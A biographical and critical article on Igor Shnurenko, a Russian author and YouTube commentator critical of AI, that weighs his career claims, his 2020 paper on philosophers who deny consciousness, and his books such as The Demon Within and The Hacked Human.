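# Igor Shnurenko: Russian journalist, author and YouTube commentator on artificial intelligence

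## Career before the books on artificial intelligence

Igor Anatolievich Shnurenko (Игорь Анатольевич Шнуренко) is a Russian writer and commentator who works in Russian, mainly on artificial intelligence. He is known for his YouTube channel and for *The Demon Within*, a popular book about the history and industry of AI, published in Russian in 2021 and in Bulgarian in 2022. He is a critic of the field and holds that "strong AI", a machine with general intelligence equal to a human's, is impossible in principle. Much of his alarm is about people he calls technocrats, who in his view already use less capable systems to manage everyone else.

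Shnurenko's career before 2020 is much harder to document. His published works establish a few dates that anyone can check. In 2020 a philosophy journal printed a two-line note about him, of the kind that authors usually supply and editors sign. Almost everything else comes from a publisher that sells his books, and the most interesting claims about his early career all appear in its sales copy.

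### The media outlet, the screenplays and Cyril Gilson

Iztok-Zapad, a Sofia publishing house that sells four of Shnurenko's books in Bulgarian, credits him with an "extensive background as a high-tech media founder and screenwriter" in the sales copy on its author page, *Igor Shnurenko*. The page does not name the media outlet or give a year for it, and it lists no film, studio, broadcaster or date for the screenwriting. "High-tech media" could mean anything from a magazine with a staff to a website with one author, and "screenwriter" could describe someone who has written a feature film, a few television episodes or only unproduced scripts.

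Shnurenko's writing offers some indirect evidence that he wrote screenplays. In *Демонът отвътре*, the Bulgarian edition of *The Demon Within*, Shnurenko (2022) says he was drawn to the subject by the chance to show a "spectacle" of scientific ideas, with mathematicians, biologists and philosophers in the leading roles. In his introduction, three invented academics quarrel over what AI is until they dissolve into the air like the islanders in *The Tempest*. He pictures AI through two film characters, the computer HAL 9000 and the android Ava, and complains that Russia makes no films about where technology is heading. Experience of writing scripts could explain this opening, but so could watching a lot of films.

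According to the publisher Iztok-Zapad, Shnurenko has written "numerous analytical materials in English" on cybernetics and the digital economy for "leading international outlets", under the pseudonym Cyril Gilson. A single title would confirm this, but the publisher gives none, and no article under that name has come to light. The bibliography of his 2020 philosophy article includes a good deal of English-language philosophy, from C. D. Broad in 1925 to Galen Strawson in 2019, along with an American philosopher's blog posts. He evidently reads English with ease, which makes the claim plausible but doesn't show that he has written for leading outlets.

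No known byline, masthead or credit dates any of Shnurenko's journalism. The earliest clue is his own recollection of the libertarian internet of the mid-1990s, which suggests that he was following the internet some 25 years before his first book on AI but doesn't show who employed him.

Iztok-Zapad also calls him a "leading analyst" of AI and an "independent expert on cybersecurity", but cites no degree, employer, certificate or technical work to support either description. "Independent" suggests that he had no employer. Unless supporting evidence turns up, both descriptions are best read as advertising. The publisher also mentions his "active participation" in conferences and seminars at the Institute of Philosophy of the Russian Academy of Sciences, the Higher School of Economics and Bauman University. This claim is a little more credible, because such events have printed programmes. But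 the page gives no dates or titles, and "active participation" might mean giving a keynote or asking a question from the audience.

One claim in the publisher's copy is easy to check against the original. Iztok-Zapad says Shnurenko published a paper called "Dark Ontology" in the journal *Philosophical Sciences* in 2020. He did, though the publisher gives only the first two words of the title. It also says the paper "sparked a broad debate", but cites no reply, review or rejoinder. The claim is therefore true at its core but somewhat inflated. One case is weak evidence about the rest of the copy, but it makes outright invention of the media outlet and the screenplays seem unlikely. Their size and importance remain uncertain.

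### What he was doing by 2020

By early 2020 Shnurenko had written a long book about AI. In an introduction dated September 2020, he says he finished *The Demon Within* before COVID, worked on a sequel during that year's quarantine, and was now writing a third volume. This is his own later account, but it is specific and nothing contradicts it. The Bulgarian text of the first book runs to more than 400 pages, so he almost certainly began it in 2019 or earlier. The introduction doesn't recall a newsroom, a company or a security job. He imagines programmers smirking as they read him and promises to explain things to people who are not "techies", as an outsider to engineering would.

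His employment at the time is better documented. The author note in *«Темная онтология» в историческом контексте «отрицания сознания»* ("'Dark Ontology' in the Historical Context of the Denial of Consciousness"; Shnurenko, 2020) lists him as a lecturer at the TechnoScience library, part of the public library system of Moscow's north-western administrative district, and as an "expert" of the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a foreign-policy think tank in Moscow. Only the library appears under the article's title, where a journal puts an author's main institution.

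"Lecturer" here translates the note's *лектор*, which means someone who gives lectures, in this case for a public library. In English the word is often an academic rank. Russian journals also tend to print an author's degree, and this note lists none, which suggests, but does not prove, that he had no doctorate. He was writing from outside the universities, though the journal published the article as an original research paper.

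The Council title probably sounds more prestigious than it is. RIAC's website has a directory of outside contributors, headed RIAC's *Authors* on one page, with a box marked "Expert search", and RIAC's *Experts* on another, with much the same people. The Council seems to use the two words interchangeably. The directory includes Yemen's ambassador to Russia, but also a master's student at Johns Hopkins University, a research assistant and a college tutor. Another list headed RIAC's *Experts* includes a postgraduate student and separately labels a Russian ambassador a "RIAC Member", so being listed as an expert evidently differs from being a member.

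On one version of the list, a political science graduate has "RIAC Expert" after his name while the people around him do not, so the phrase may have some narrower use. The graduate may also just have written it into his own description. Either way, the title does not imply a salary, a seat on the Council or a test of competence in AI. It most likely means that Shnurenko had contributed something to RIAC, though the journal's note does not specify what.

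The accounts from the journal and the publisher, Iztok-Zapad, hardly overlap. Iztok-Zapad omits the library and the Council, while the journal note omits the media outlet, the screenplays and the cybersecurity. The accounts are compatible, since a former media founder could also lecture in a library, but neither corroborates the other on any job he held.

### Strong AI and the technocrats

By 2020, Shnurenko was already using most of the vocabulary of his later work. He uses "strong AI" to mean a machine that matches human intelligence in general, whereas philosophers often use it in John Searle's sense, for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. The two ideas are closely related for Shnurenko because he maintains that no human cognition can take place without consciousness. Someone who accepts this, and also thinks that machines have no conscious experience,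 has a reason to doubt that any amount of computing power would give them human-level intelligence, though people who think intelligence is a matter of what a system can do will reject his premise about consciousness.

"Technocrat" ordinarily means an expert who holds power because of their technical knowledge. Shnurenko extends the word to officials, executives and engineers who treat people as systems to be computed and managed. In the 2020 article he ties it to "calculating the future", a phrase he takes from Martin Heidegger. He argues that technocratic elites forecast the future in order to control it, and that once they have power over history, they want history to stop so that they don't lose that power. In his account, they must also follow their own plan, and anyone among them who resists it becomes an enemy.

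He also writes that technocrats equate free will with freedom of choice and, since a robot can already choose between algorithms, conclude that it has roughly as much free will as a person. Shnurenko replies that treating robots as people's equals lowers people to the level of robots. In his account, technocrats prefer robots because a robot pursues a definite goal and is therefore predictable. People have moods, which he, again following Heidegger, understands as a stance towards the world as a whole. Because of these moods, he argues, nobody can calculate what a person intends, so technocrats cannot control people.

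In the introduction to *The Demon Within*, Shnurenko links the technocrats more closely to the computer industry. He writes that statistical models displaced the logic-based AI of the twentieth century and did well at computer vision and at imitating human language, after which technocrats began to think they could do anything. In his parody of their reasoning, predicting what will happen outside the window in the next second used to require physics, but a supercomputer fed a great many videos of the view now gives a better forecast, so the physics institutes may as well close. The technocrats would keep a few people in each science to supply the machine with data. A few pages later he also applies the word to those promoting digitalisation in Russia, who he says want the profits from new technology and would rather ordinary people took no interest in the future it brings.

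Shnurenko uses "technocrats" to cover Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum, whose "fourth industrial revolution" he treats as the technocrats' programme, as well as machine-learning engineers and the people who run Russia's digitalisation. These groups need not agree about free will or anything else. He writes that technocrats are less and less afraid to declare robots as free as humans, but he names nobody who has declared it.

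## The 2020 article against philosophers who deny consciousness

Shnurenko makes his fullest argument about the technocrats in his 2020 article on "dark ontology", which appeared in the *Russian Journal of Philosophical Sciences* (vol. 63, no. 4, pp. 64–83). Its stated subject is a list of "axioms" that the American philosopher Levi Bryant posted on his blog, but Shnurenko spends the first eight pages on the philosophers he regards as Bryant's forerunners and only properly discusses the axioms from the ninth.

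Shnurenko calls these philosophers "deniers", a label he takes from the British philosopher Galen Strawson. Strawson uses "denial of consciousness" for the view that conscious experience does not exist or is an illusion, which he considers the silliest claim anyone has ever made. His list includes Brian Farrell, Paul Feyerabend, Richard Rorty, Daniel Dennett and Paul Churchland. Shnurenko concedes that hardly any of them would accept the description. He explains this by saying that they don't follow their own thoughts to the end, and that some of them also like to shock. This is a risky way to begin, because it lets him set aside what these philosophers say they believe.

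### Does calling experience an illusion refute itself?

Shnurenko's first argument is logical: if all experience is an illusion, then the sense that experience is an illusion must be an illusion too. He compares the resulting contradiction to the liar paradox, in which Epimenides the Cretan declared that all Cretans are liars.

This doesn't work as stated. A liar paradox needs a sentence about its own truth, and "experience is an illusion" is a theory about experience, not about theories. Someone can hold it without thinking that all beliefs are false. (Even the Epimenides version is not a strict paradox. His statement can simply be false, provided that some other Cretan is honest.)

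A related argument is better. In an illusion, something seems to be so to somebody. If it seems to a woman that she is in pain, that seeming already looks like an experience, so anyone who explains experience away as an illusion still has at least one experience to explain. Many people find this argument decisive, and illusionists have had to answer it.

Dennett answered in 2018 that of course consciousness exists, but "it just isn't what most people think it is". Keith Frankish, a leading defender of illusionism, specifically rejects "phenomenal consciousness, as usually conceived" in a 2016 paper quoted in Philosophy Now's *The Illusion of Illusionism*. He means the private, qualitative "what-it's-like" properties that experiences are supposed to have, such as the felt redness of red. Frankish thinks that experiences lack these properties and that introspection misrepresents experiences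 as having them. On his view, people still see tomatoes and wince when they burn themselves.

In *Phenomenal Consciousness*, an exchange with a critic named Clark, Frankish compares this to a still picture of a spiral that appears to turn. Nothing is turning in the picture or in the viewer's head. The viewer's brain represents movement, which is all the illusion requires. He says phenomenal properties exist only as "intentional objects of our mental attitudes", the way ghosts exist for people who believe in them. On this account, seeming is a kind of representing, and the experience that remains need not have the disputed properties.

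Many philosophers find it incredible that the hurting of a pain could be a matter of representation alone. They disagree with illusionists about what seeming is, but that doesn't show that illusionists contradict themselves. Shnurenko quotes a 1991 passage in which Dennett gives people total, "dictatorial" authority over the account of how things seem to them, but not over what is actually going on inside them. The more natural reading is that Dennett is not denying that things seem a certain way to people, but Shnurenko takes the passage as an example of scientists cutting off the part of consciousness they find inconvenient. His references do not include Frankish's paper, the standard statement of illusionism.

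In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, Tartaglia makes a more careful version of the self-refutation charge. He agrees with Frankish that if physicalism (roughly, the view that everything is physical) is true, phenomenal consciousness must be an illusion. But he worries that physicalist illusionism undermines the evidence we used to form a physical picture of the world, and leads to scepticism about philosophical reflection generally. This is close to Shnurenko's point that there is no human knowledge without conscious experience. Tartaglia's solution is to reject physicalism but keep illusionism, which Shnurenko would be unlikely to welcome.

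Not all Russian philosophers share Strawson's view that denying consciousness is absurd on its face. Kuznetsov (2024), in *The Elimination of Phenomenal Consciousness and Its Possibility*, examines three main lines of argument for the existence of phenomenal consciousness, finds a paradox in them, and concludes that illusionism is not obviously false. The paper is not a reply to Shnurenko.

### Mary's room and the attack on Dennett

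Shnurenko's next argument is about what physical knowledge leaves out. He starts with John Locke, who wrote that a child who saw only black and white until adulthood would have no more idea of scarlet than someone who has never eaten a pineapple has of its taste. He then describes Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment about Mary, a brilliant scientist who has to work in a black-and-white room with a black-and-white television. She knows everything about the physical processes involved in seeing colour, but she has never seen any. Jackson asks whether she learns something new when she finally sees a red tomato.

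Shnurenko adds examples similar to Mary. C. D. Broad's archangel, from 1925, has unlimited mathematical powers and knows all of chemistry in theory, yet is shocked when it actually smells something foul. Herbert Feigl's Martian studies human behaviour thoroughly but is not acquainted with human feelings, so it cannot share what people feel at a ceremony for the dead of the First World War. The physicist Arthur Eddington asked what a person with no sense of humour could know about jokes, and Shnurenko uses a version of his question as a heading.

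Most people intuitively think that Mary does learn something. If what she learns is a fact, then the physical facts are not all the facts, which counts against physicalism. One well-known reply is that she gains an ability, such as recognising or imagining red, but no new fact. Dennett replies that we underestimate what knowing everything physical would involve, and that Mary would not be surprised if she really knew it all. Jackson himself later gave up his conclusion and became a physicalist. Shnurenko asks Jackson's question and moves on to Broad without discussing any of this, so the example illustrates his view but does not prove it.

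Shnurenko treats Dennett more sharply. According to him, Dennett borrowed Feigl's Martians and turned them into his own disciples, who understand people perfectly, and whatever they fail to understand does not exist. Dennett remarks that a later verbal report is normally enough to credit someone with an experience, and Shnurenko objects that a report is not an experience. He also cites the Russian philosopher David Dubrovsky, who noted that Dennett mocks Descartes for picturing the mind as a theatre and then builds plenty of stage scenery himself.

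The complaint about verbal reports has some force. People have experiences they never report, and a report is at best evidence of an experience, so a theory that equated the two would miss something. Shnurenko makes a weaker objection when he asks why Dennett wants a science of consciousness if consciousness is an illusion. Psychologists have long studied optical illusions to learn why people see what isn't there.

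### Bryant's flat ontology and his axioms

An ontology is a theory of what exists. Bryant calls his own "onticology", and its best-known feature is that it is "flat". Shnurenko summarises it in four theses from the last chapter of Bryant's book:

1. No entity has priority over the others, for example as their foundation or basic element.
2. The world as a single whole does not exist. There are many objects in many relations.
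3. No kind of relation between objects has priority over other kinds. (This includes the relation between a human mind and the world, which much of modern philosophy has put at the centre.)
4. Things either exist or they don't, with no degrees in between.

People, atoms, stones, planets and countries therefore all exist on equal terms. This is a claim about existence, not worth, though Shnurenko takes it as a demotion of people. A flat ontologist can think that a child and a pebble both fully exist and still run into the road only for the child. The publisher's summary of Bryant's *The Democracy of Objects* (2011) does describe human subjects as "a variant of objects", but it also describes objects at every scale as existing "without being reducible to other objects". On that view, a mind is not just its atoms, which is an odd doctrine to place at the end of a line of people who wanted to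 get rid of minds. A passage that Bryant quotes at the start of his introduction even describes minds as "the most gifted members known to us" of a democracy.

The "dark ontology" is a separate and much shorter work, a numbered list of assertions without supporting arguments. Shnurenko compares it to Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, to Bryant's disadvantage. These are the axioms he quotes by number, in paraphrase:

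- **6:** Being has no plan, only anarchy and chance.
- **7:** There is no supernatural causation of any kind.
- **10:** Nothing happens without a physical or material substrate. There is no magic.
- **19:** The worst abuses in history come from people's certainty that they are serving a historical goal or an afterlife.
- **21:** Humans are a special kind of animal among other animals, but not the culmination of existence.
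- **22:** Human cognitive abilities have biological roots.
- **23:** The human nervous system turns out to be able to develop itself in ways that go beyond its original evolutionary ends.

None of these denies consciousness. Number 22 presupposes that people have cognitive abilities and proposes an origin for them. Shnurenko relies on interpretation to connect them to a denial of consciousness. He argues that by "supernatural" Bryant means any metaphysics, including any account of people that does not reduce to physical processes. He also reads Bryant as an emergentist, someone who thinks that complex systems acquire properties their parts lack, and complains that the word "emergence" gives scientists an excuse not to explain consciousness. That complaint is fair against anyone who uses the word without explaining further. But an emergentist about consciousness thinks that it has emerged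 and therefore exists.

Bryant's comments from the same week also support this reading. In Footnotes2Plato's *Reflections on nihilism as a belief system* (2013), the philosopher Matthew David Segall quoted and criticised another axiom, "there is no meaning to existence or anything in the universe". Bryant defended himself in the comments, using the example of nicotine withdrawal, which makes other people seem unbearable. Learning that the cause is chemical helps smokers hold back, he wrote, but they "still experience everything they did before". He also said he was working on a theory that would include lived experience alongside signs and matter. He was worried about religion in American politics, especially believers who ignore climate change because they think they know how the world will end.

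Shnurenko has a stronger argument when he asks how Bryant can pass moral judgement on history, as he does in axiom 19, after rejecting all purposes. Segall had raised a similar objection seven years earlier, asking how a nihilist can declare the universe meaningless without making another myth, if humans cannot help making them. Bryant replied on Footnotes2Plato that science has methods for correcting the human habit of seeing motives everywhere, and that it predicts better than the alternatives. That is a decent answer about facts, but it does less to justify the moral judgement. Still, someone can believe that the universe has no purpose and object to cruelty, as Bryant evidently did.

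Some details in the article are wrong. Shnurenko places Bryant at the University of Texas at Austin and finds it curious that his opponent Strawson teaches there too. Strawson does teach there, but Bryant is a professor at Collin College, outside Dallas, according to AbeBooks' author profile *Levi Bryant*. Shnurenko also dates the axioms to 2010, with additions from 2013, but his own reference list dates the axioms to 14 May 2013 and the additions to 15 May. The 2010 item in the list is a different manifesto. These errors don't affect the philosophy, but they suggest that he didn't know much about Bryant's circumstances, which his next claim depends on.

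### The technocratic demand

Shnurenko claims that Bryant supplied what the technocrats had ordered, and he calls the axioms a manifesto for them. He argues that Jacques Derrida, Michel Foucault and Gilles Deleuze had already removed the human being from the centre of philosophy, which made it easier to push people aside for Klaus Schwab's "fourth industrial revolution". In his view, technocrats have no use for a person who can step outside the future they have calculated, and they mean to conquer the last frontier, the human body, brain and consciousness.

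Shnurenko also complains that technocrats lower people to the level of robots by reducing free will to choice. But people and robots could both make choices and still differ in every other respect. Someone who says a robot can choose hasn't said whether it can suffer or whether anyone may switch it off. Defining free will as choice also doesn't require denying consciousness, since a person could accept that definition and be as sure as Strawson that experience is real.

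Shnurenko gives little evidence of a link between Bryant and the technocrats. He says that the axioms are fashionable among technocrats and that researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and AI took notice of them, but he names no such researcher and cites no source for this. The dates don't support the link either, because Bryant posted the axioms in 2013 and the book by Schwab that Shnurenko cites came out in 2016. A demand can exist before anyone writes a book about it, but then he needs other evidence of it.

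Even if the link were real, it would not make the philosophy false. Ballistics was useful to artillery officers, and its equations still correctly predicted where shells would land. Interests can explain why a weak idea gets more attention than it deserves, and they are a good reason to check the arguments twice. They can also matter morally, if officials use "consciousness is an illusion" as an excuse to ignore what people feel. But illusionism doesn't justify ignoring it, since on Frankish's account people still have pains and still mind them.

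Shnurenko also has a religious reason for thinking the stakes are high. He cites the Russian philosopher N. N. Rostova for the idea that God is consciousness in its fullest form, and says the deniers reject religious experience so fiercely because it would bring down their whole theory at once. Readers who share Rostova's idea will see denying consciousness as close to denying God, but for others it is an extra premise that Shnurenko does not argue for.

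### Reception and the link to AI

There is no visible evidence for his Bulgarian publisher's claim that the article "sparked a broad debate." PhilArchive lists 29 downloads and no citations for the article. Such databases can easily miss Russian-language citations, so there may be some, but no published reply has been found. Bryant's axioms, by contrast, started a small debate in 2013. Several bloggers answered them within days, and Segall's post alone drew 69 responses.

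The article has mattered more to Shnurenko's career than to philosophy. In it he argues, with references, that a mind is not a computation, which is the premise behind his criticism of AI and his rejection of strong AI. He also mentions the opposite hope, that a superintelligence might emerge from the chaos of information flows as consciousness supposedly emerged from biology, and treats it as faith. His criticism of AI predates the article, since by his own account he had finished *The Demon Within* before the pandemic.

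Even if Shnurenko completely refuted the deniers, he would not have established this premise. David Chalmers, whose division of consciousness into "easy" and hard problems Shnurenko borrows, believes that experience is real and that physics does not explain it, but he also thinks that a computer with the right organisation could be conscious. To rule that out, Shnurenko needs a separate argument that machines cannot have experience. He comes closest in the passage on moods, where he says that an algorithm running a robot does not need the idea of "the world as a whole".

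## The Demon Within and the books that followed

The Russian publisher Nashe Zavtra ("Our Tomorrow") published *The Demon Within: Anatomy of Artificial Intelligence* (*Демон внутри*) in 2021. In the introduction, dated September 2020, Shnurenko complains that headlines about AI make some people euphoric and others afraid, while hardly anyone analyses the subject or studies its history. He thinks people need that history to judge the risks for themselves without relying on myths, propaganda or conspiracy theories. He also wants to give more credit to scientists from Germany, Russia, Poland and Finland, since most accounts tell the story from the American and British side. This complaint is fair, as few popular books mention Seppo Linnainmaa, the Finnish student who published the modern form of the algorithm behind neural network training in 1970.

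Shnurenko writes that people should learn to use AI for the good of all humanity and to raise their own creative and cognitive abilities. He objects to its use to divide, watch and kill people.

### From the mines to Big Sur

In the book's introduction, Shnurenko describes what AI means to different people. For Thierry, a Congolese boy, it is a job in a cramped tin mine. For a Chinese engineer, it is endless rows of servers whose water cooling he has to change. For a housewife in Texas, it is the Alexa speaker in the corner, which tells her that she has 12 years left to live, then apologises and corrects the figure to 21. Shnurenko says that all three work for Jeff Bezos.

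An early chapter on "what is inside the black box" follows this chain through minerals, "tantalum wars", assembly, data ("invisible gold") and "mechanical Turks", named after Amazon's marketplace for small, badly paid online tasks. One heading refers to a Bolivian legend in which the tears of the volcano Tunupa helped to form a salt flat, now prized for its lithium. Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler tell the same legend in their 2018 essay *Anatomy of an AI System*, which analyses an Amazon Echo and covers tantalum, Mechanical Turk and the user as a resource. Shnurenko's subtitle is also close to their title, so he almost certainly drew on them. Their essay gives the chapter a decent foundation, but the idea of AI as a pyramid of minerals, labour and data is not original to him.

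The longest chapter, at 58 pages, is a history that runs from the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns from punched cards, to Alan Turing and the breaking of the German Enigma cipher. It contains an "exclusive interview" with Marian Rejewski, the Polish mathematician who first worked out Enigma's wiring in 1932. Rejewski died in 1980, and the 13-page interview is almost certainly imaginary, like the quarrelling professors in the introduction, with "exclusive" as a joke. Shnurenko could have based it on Rejewski's memoirs or on what he told a historian in the late 1970s, but the book alone is not a reliable source for Rejewski's words.

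A short chapter, "The Techno-Samurai Attack", covers Japan's "fifth-generation" project, which the government launched in 1982 to build computers for logic-based AI and ended about a decade later with little commercial success. Shnurenko blames centralisation for the failure. Another common explanation is that cheap general-purpose chips overtook the specialised machines. Either way, the episode supports his view that technocrats cannot calculate the future, since a rich state with excellent engineers planned for it in detail and was wrong.

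He then turns to neural networks and the obstacles to strong AI. One heading, "Artificial Intelligence Runs into a Barrier of Meaning", nearly repeats the title of a 2018 *New York Times* article by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who argued that AI systems fail in strange ways because they don't understand what they process. This part of the book has probably aged the most, because language models have since overcome many of the practical obstacles that critics listed in 2019, such as working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Shnurenko also objects in principle that there is no human cognition without consciousness. Later progress doesn't refute this objection, which doesn't depend on such failures, but the failures no longer lend it much support.

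The chapter on the race between the United States and China covers China's "Sputnik moment", the competition for researchers and Donald Trump's wish to close the United States off. It also has a heading on Russia as an investor in Chinese AI. Russia features more in the chapter on transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits, including death. Shnurenko includes the "common cause", the nineteenth-century Russian philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov's doctrine that humanity's shared task was to resurrect the dead by scientific means. Another heading is about Russian cosmonauts in Big Sur, the stretch of Californian coast where the Esalen Institute ran Soviet-American exchanges in the 1980s.

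### Can statistics replace science?

The parody about the view from the window, in which a supercomputer with enough video out-predicts the physicists, is part of a longer argument in Shnurenko's introduction. It goes roughly like this:

1. Statistical models have almost completely replaced logic-based AI, with good results in vision and language.
2. Technocrats concluded that the method works for everything. Load all of today's data into a machine, and it will give an exact forecast for tomorrow.
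3. If so, discovery no longer takes intuition, experience or education. The world can do without another Einstein or Mendeleev, because it is enough to connect some sensors to a processor.
4. Society therefore stops supporting the people who make theories, and "data science" burns up what remains of Europe's great scientific tradition.

The first step is broadly right. Shnurenko names nobody who holds the second, but Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, argued in 2008 that the flood of data was making theory obsolete. That view was never common among scientists.

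Weather forecasting is a good test because it is roughly what the parody describes. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a neural network trained on about four decades of weather records, beat the leading physics-based forecast on roughly 90% of the measures its makers checked. But physicists had helped produce those records, using a physical model of the atmosphere to fill the gaps between observations. The weather institutes also stayed open, and the European one now runs a neural network alongside its physical model.

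A deeper problem with forecasting from video alone is that the footage may not include the event to be predicted. A total solar eclipse comes to any given place about once in 375 years on average. A camera that has filmed the same window for a decade has most likely never recorded one, but an astronomer with a theory of orbits can predict to the second when it will go dark. Shnurenko is right that good forecasts are not a substitute for understanding, particularly when something happens that is not in the data. He has much less support for his claim that technocrats are getting rid of the people who understand. He would need evidence such as closed institutes or shrinking budgets, and he gives none in the introduction.

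Shnurenko gives another example to counter programmers who think a little more code will explain human beings completely. He says researchers have spent decades studying a nematode worm with only 800 neurons and still can't predict what "this dimwit" will do in the next second. The worm they have studied most, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, has only 302 neurons in its usual hermaphrodite form, which makes his argument stronger. Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm in 1986, and when Shnurenko was writing, nobody had turned it into a simulation that behaved like the whole animal. Taken literally, though, his claim is too strong, because a worm that is crawling forwards is usually still doing so a second later.

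The book's epigraph makes a similar point, that not everything that counts can be counted. The sociologist William Bruce Cameron wrote the line in 1963, though Shnurenko, like many people, credits it to Einstein.

### The prophecy of machine rule

Shnurenko's second argument is about people who call the rule of machines inevitable. He believes the future is open, and that anyone who presents one version of it under the motto "there is no other way" is trying to impose that version. In his view, those who say humanity can only negotiate the terms of its surrender want to make that happen.

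In his account, the forecast comes true because people lose the will to resist it. They first have to be apart from each other, so that they lose the motive to communicate. Then they have to lose interest in what matters, which he suggests may be why the "attention economy" exists. Someone absorbed in a private virtual world stops thinking critically, and stops thinking about their family, their society and a future they could otherwise change.

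Prophecies can be self-fulfilling, as when enough depositors believe a bank will fail that they withdraw their money and it does. The book's chapter on the United States and China has a better example than machine rule, since each government can justify racing by saying the other will race anyway. The argument also fits Shnurenko's position on strong AI. If machines can never match human intelligence, they can't rule by themselves, and talk of their inevitable rule mostly helps the people who own them.

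But a prediction can also help prevent what it predicts. Many of those who say that machines may take over are trying to frighten people into preventing it, and Shnurenko makes predictions of this kind too. He writes flatly that "smart things" will kill us in the next war, and presumably doesn't want them to. He attributes one motive to all these people, but he would have to look at who is speaking and what they propose to do to tell a warning from a sales pitch.

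### Russia as a digital colony

Shnurenko is harshest about Russia in the introduction. He writes that the country that sent the first man into space has stopped thinking about the future. It was among the first to adopt contactless banking, cryptocurrencies, facial recognition, distance learning and "social monitoring", but it doesn't discuss the problems they cause or even understand them. He says the government pushes digitalisation as a campaign from which the big players can profit, while Russians look for their social ideal in eighteenth-century court intrigues.

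His explanation is that Russia is "not a metropole but a colony". English-language mass culture supplies its fears and its images of the future, and Russia in return supplies the "new oil", human behaviour, under the brand name Urals. (Urals is the grade of crude that Russia exports.)

He exaggerates the silence. The activist Alyona Popova took the Moscow authorities to court over facial recognition in 2019, and the city's Social Monitoring app, which tracked COVID patients at home, caused a public row in spring 2020 when it fined people who had not broken quarantine. His statement that Russia makes no films on these themes is also hard to reconcile with the 2018 Russian television series *Better Than Us*, which is about an android and was later bought by Netflix. The more modest complaint, that the state introduced these systems much faster than the public could debate them, is well founded.

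Shnurenko admits there are serious English books about where technology is heading. He says their main function is to give the system feedback, so that those who benefit from the system can find its weak points and prepare. This claim is nearly impossible to test, because on his view both criticism and a lack of it would show that the system controls people's minds.

### What he says about the pandemic

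Shnurenko wrote the introduction in the first year of COVID, and it contains his most serious insinuations. He says the "so-called" coronavirus pandemic showed that automated factories would keep running if the whole population were locked up at home, that the "brave new world" doesn't need so many people, and that "we already see" how someone is regulating our numbers, "for now gently". Later he adds that frightened people will put up with anything, and that absurd orders combined with digital controls let technocrats "format" minds, starting with children's.

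He offers no evidence for any of this in the introduction, which has no mortality figures, documents or named officials. The world's population grew by more than 70 million in 2020, so any attempt to reduce it was failing. American industrial output fell by more than a tenth in April 2020, the steepest monthly fall on record. A fully automated factory might well have kept going, but most factories needed people. Shnurenko's claim that governments used the emergency to extend digital surveillance is better supported, as Moscow's app shows. But that doesn't make the pandemic a pretext, and it has nothing to do with reducing the population. Oddly, he warns readers against conspiracy theories on the same page as his remarks about population.

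### The hacked human and the digital Leviathan

The sequel, *The Hacked Human*, originated during the 2020 lockdown. Shnurenko presents it as a study of how the large-scale spread of AI systems into everyday life affects people and society. A "hacked human" is someone whose attention, feelings and choices are steered by digital systems. The 2023 Bulgarian edition, *The Hacked Man. Homo fractus*, adds a Latin phrase meaning "broken human" to the title.

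Digital systems influence people, but "hacked" suggests something close to full control, and there is little evidence of that. In a 2012 experiment, Facebook changed the emotional tone of the posts that 689,003 users saw. Those who saw fewer positive posts went on to use fewer positive words, by about one word in a thousand. This effect is far too small to count as taking over a personality, though it came from one week of one crude intervention, and years of personalised feeds could do more.

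The same book introduces the "digital Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state. Shnurenko uses the term for a global power with the features of a state, formed by digital platforms and their algorithms. In his account, a "swarm consciousness" then replaces the hacked human's lost personality.

The comparison is partly right. Platforms make rules for billions of people, monitor whether they follow them and expel those who don't. But platforms have no army or police, and states can still overrule them. In March 2022, after Shnurenko wrote the book, the Russian authorities blocked Facebook and Instagram. Many Russians got round the block, but platforms that a government can ban so easily are hard to describe as global sovereigns.

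The concept of the digital Leviathan has also broadened. In a note to Shnurenko's 2026 book on Jeffrey Epstein, his translator Rayko Popov defines it as a conglomerate of machines (mainly AI systems), the people who service them, and every kind of hybrid between the two. Popov also includes today's "faceless" political class. The term now explains less, because it is hard to say who in public life it would exclude.

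### The later books

Almost all the dates for the later books come from the publisher Iztok-Zapad, which followed *The Hacked Man* with Shnurenko's *To Kill Leviathan* (2024) and *Epstein Archipelago* (2026). Its description of Shnurenko also lists *The God Killer* and *The Tower Manager* without dates, but it sells neither book. The page doesn't mention *Foundations of Systems Thinking*, another title under Shnurenko's name.

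| Book | Date on record | Is it about AI? |
|---|---|---|
| *The Hacked Human* | Written in 2020; Bulgarian edition 23 March 2023, 400 pages | Yes, mainly its effects on people and society |
| *To Kill Leviathan* | Bulgarian edition 15 February 2024, 416 pages | Probably in part; the publisher files it under globalisation and geopolitics |
| *The God Killer* | None | In part; the publisher describes it as a book on transhumanism and technological elites |
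| *The Tower Manager* | None | A dystopian novel about "digital totalitarianism" |
| *Foundations of Systems Thinking* | None | Unclear |
| *Epstein Archipelago* | Bulgarian edition 30 March 2026, 192 pages | Only at the margins |

In September 2020 Shnurenko was also working on a third volume, a history of AI as an idea and a practice that would explain how the digital Leviathan came about. Judging by its title, *To Kill Leviathan* seems the most likely match, but the volume could also be *The God Killer*. Both titles may even refer to the same book, since the publisher describes one and sells the other.

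*Epstein Archipelago* is the book furthest from Shnurenko's usual subject. He wrote it specially for Iztok-Zapad. The introduction discusses the millions of documents on Epstein that the US Justice Department released on 30 January 2026, and the book came out two months later. Shnurenko describes a worldwide "archipelago" of closed estates whose owners have abolished both law and ordinary morality. He compares these estates to the "legislative sandboxes" that technocrats like, which he defines as places where laws don't apply. His translator's footnote on the same page explains more accurately that a sandbox lets companies test new products without following every current rule, while the authorities assess the risks. Criminal law still applies in a sandbox. AI comes up mostly in connection with the Leviathan and the swarm, Shnurenko's word for Epstein's network.

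### The Bulgarian series and its readers

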